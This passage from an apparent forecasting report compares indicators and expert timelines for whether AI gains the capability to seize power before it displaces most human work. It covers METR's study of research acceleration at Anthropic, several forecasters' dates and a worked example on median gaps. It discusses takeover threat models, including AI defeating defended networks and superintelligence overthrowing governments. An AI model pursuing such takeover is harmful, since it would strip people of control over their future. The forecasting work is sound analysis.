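| Cyber tests against defended networks | Whether AI can win when people and their AI fight back | Takeover | The defenders in the test may be weaker than real ones |
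| Remote-work tests | The share of real computer-based jobs that AI finishes to a client's standard | Displacement | Some of the same skills, such as planning, would help in a takeover |
| Cost per completed job | What an employer pays for running, checking and redoing the work | Takeover, because employers keep people for longer | Developers may sell below cost to win customers |
| Output per worker outside software | Whether AI is changing the rest of the economy | Displacement | Other technology can raise it, and so can AI that only helps people |

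The share of computing power that a company uses for research can be a misleading indicator of which comes first. Suppose a company triples its total computing power in a year and raises the research share from 60% to 80%. The share left for customers halves, but customers still get one and a half times as much computing power as before. Displacement could therefore speed up even though the higher research share suggests that takeover is more likely to come first.

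A rising score in cyber tests matters most if the defenders in the test have the best AI available to real defenders. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of attacks on undefended networks and 5% of attacks on defended ones. If its successor scores 90% and 5%, AI has become better at hacking, but the test provides no evidence that AI is closer to defeating opponents who resist.

Output per worker is the best evidence of change in the wider economy. But by the time national statistics show it clearly rising in shops, hospitals and building firms, displacement might be well under way.

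### Measuring models that nobody can buy

Outsiders see only public models, so they may notice an acceleration months after it begins. METR finished its study of Anthropic at the end of October 2026. At that time, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models: one had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October.

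Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated in its system card for Haiku 5.5 that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and that METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as one jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in the rate of progress.

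METR's figure can't show which path is ahead. It measures progress on tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved much more slowly at work that is hard to check. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But if Anthropic is right that the redacted evidence would help its competitors, companies have the strongest reason to hide the most informative indicators.

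### When will AI automate AI research?

Several forecasters expect AI to automate AI research before it can do every other job. They disagree about when, and they define similarly named milestones differently.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his AI Futures Project colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which they say could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much.

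The definition of "Superhuman AI Researcher" is weaker than the name suggests. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to Cotra's research parity, and people could still be useful to such a company. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra mentions a stricter test she used earlier in the year, which is met if firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%.

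Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their detailed model gave February 2027 after they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model with the fastest progress had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. So the February date comes from a small, unusual set of simulations, produced by a model that had just made a bad prediction. The simpler methods are easier to trust, though they too rely on surveys of employees or on evidence that outsiders can't check.

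Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Greenblatt expects slower progress. In the Redwood Research post, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, roughly double his previous estimate. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, his interview with Patel, he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that is better than people at every job around 2033. He gave these dates before METR published its report on Anthropic.

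### Why two or three years can mean one

Greenblatt's median dates for the two milestones are two to three years apart, yet he expects the second to follow within about a year of the first. The difference arises because the chance of a very long wait makes the second median later.

Suppose AI is equally likely to automate research in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033 or 2035. AI that can do every job then has a 70% chance of arriving one year later and a 30% chance of arriving ten years later.

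| Research automated (20% each) | Every job, if the wait is 1 year | Every job, if the wait is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2037 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2039 |
| 2031 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 2033 | 2034 | 2043 |
| 2035 | 2036 | 2045 |

The median date for automated research is 2031. Each date in the middle column has a probability of 14%, so the chance that AI can do every job is 42% by 2032 and 56% by 2034. The median date for AI that can do every job is therefore 2034, three years after the median for research, although the most likely gap between the two is one year.

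A single gap of three years describes neither a one-year wait nor a ten-year wait, and the difference matters for which path comes first. If the wait is one year, employers will have had little time to replace anyone by the time AI can do every job, and AI may become able to seize power at about the same time. If the wait is ten years, automated research has probably run into diminishing returns, and employers have a decade to put weaker AI to work.

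### Forecasts of AI that can do most jobs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as an AI on the market that:

- beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do;
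- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming the panel did agree, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

This definition is fairly close to labor capability in office work, though it requires more skill than most jobs do. Like labor capability, it includes AI that is too expensive to replace many workers. But it excludes an AI that its developer keeps in the laboratory, even if that AI could seize power. Takeover capability could therefore come before the panel's AGI simply because no one had put the model on sale.

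The panel has been too cautious about software. Its median experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% was 2030. If the horizon of about a working week in METR's November update is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still a quarter as long, AI has already passed eight hours and reached about ten. The panel may be equally wrong about AGI, but AI has improved fastest in software, so the panel may not have made the same error about other jobs.

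Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines general AI by a list of tests, some involving robotics. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median forecast of October 2032. On September 4, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported a median of February 2033.

Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The date for full automation had moved 48 years since the previous survey, and Sarma and colleagues say that different wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The 69 years between the two forecasts are therefore not a reliable estimate of the deployment gap.

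### Does anyone forecast takeover capability?

Few forecasters have estimated when AI will be able to seize power. One who has is Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He sees about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow governments will exist within a year if development continues at its current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*.

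Economy-wide displacement will almost certainly take more than a year, so his estimate implies at least a one-in-three chance that takeover capability comes first.

Cotra has also become more alarmed. She says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and she expects AI that emerges from a strong feedback loop in research to overpower humanity easily. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that most people who worry about such risks still think the risks are more likely a few years away.

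These warnings are not independent. Christiano and Cotra are married, and both rely on METR's report on Anthropic, as do Lifland and his colleagues. Christiano also cites AI's recent results in mathematics, another subject where answers are easy to check.

Other forecasts are too vague to distinguish between the two paths. Lifland worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, but an OpenAI employee known as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction, while others mean something like gradual disempowerment.

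Kokotajlo is one of the few who give an explicit sequence. In an interview reported by Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he said that companies would first automate coding and AI research, that the resulting AI would quickly become superintelligent, and that mass unemployment would begin between 2028 and 2030. If superintelligence is enough for a takeover, AI would be able to seize power when mass unemployment was only beginning.

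A better survey would ask about the order directly. Forecasters could estimate the chance that some AI will be able to seize power before AI does half of all paid work, then say how their answer would change if AI had automated its own research. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar format in a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted what would happen to society if AI research sped up. But predictions about takeover capability would be hard to score, because nobody could be sure an AI had it unless the AI tried and succeeded. Forecasters would instead have to predict something observable, such as the first time an AI breaks into a well-defended network whose staff know the attack is coming.
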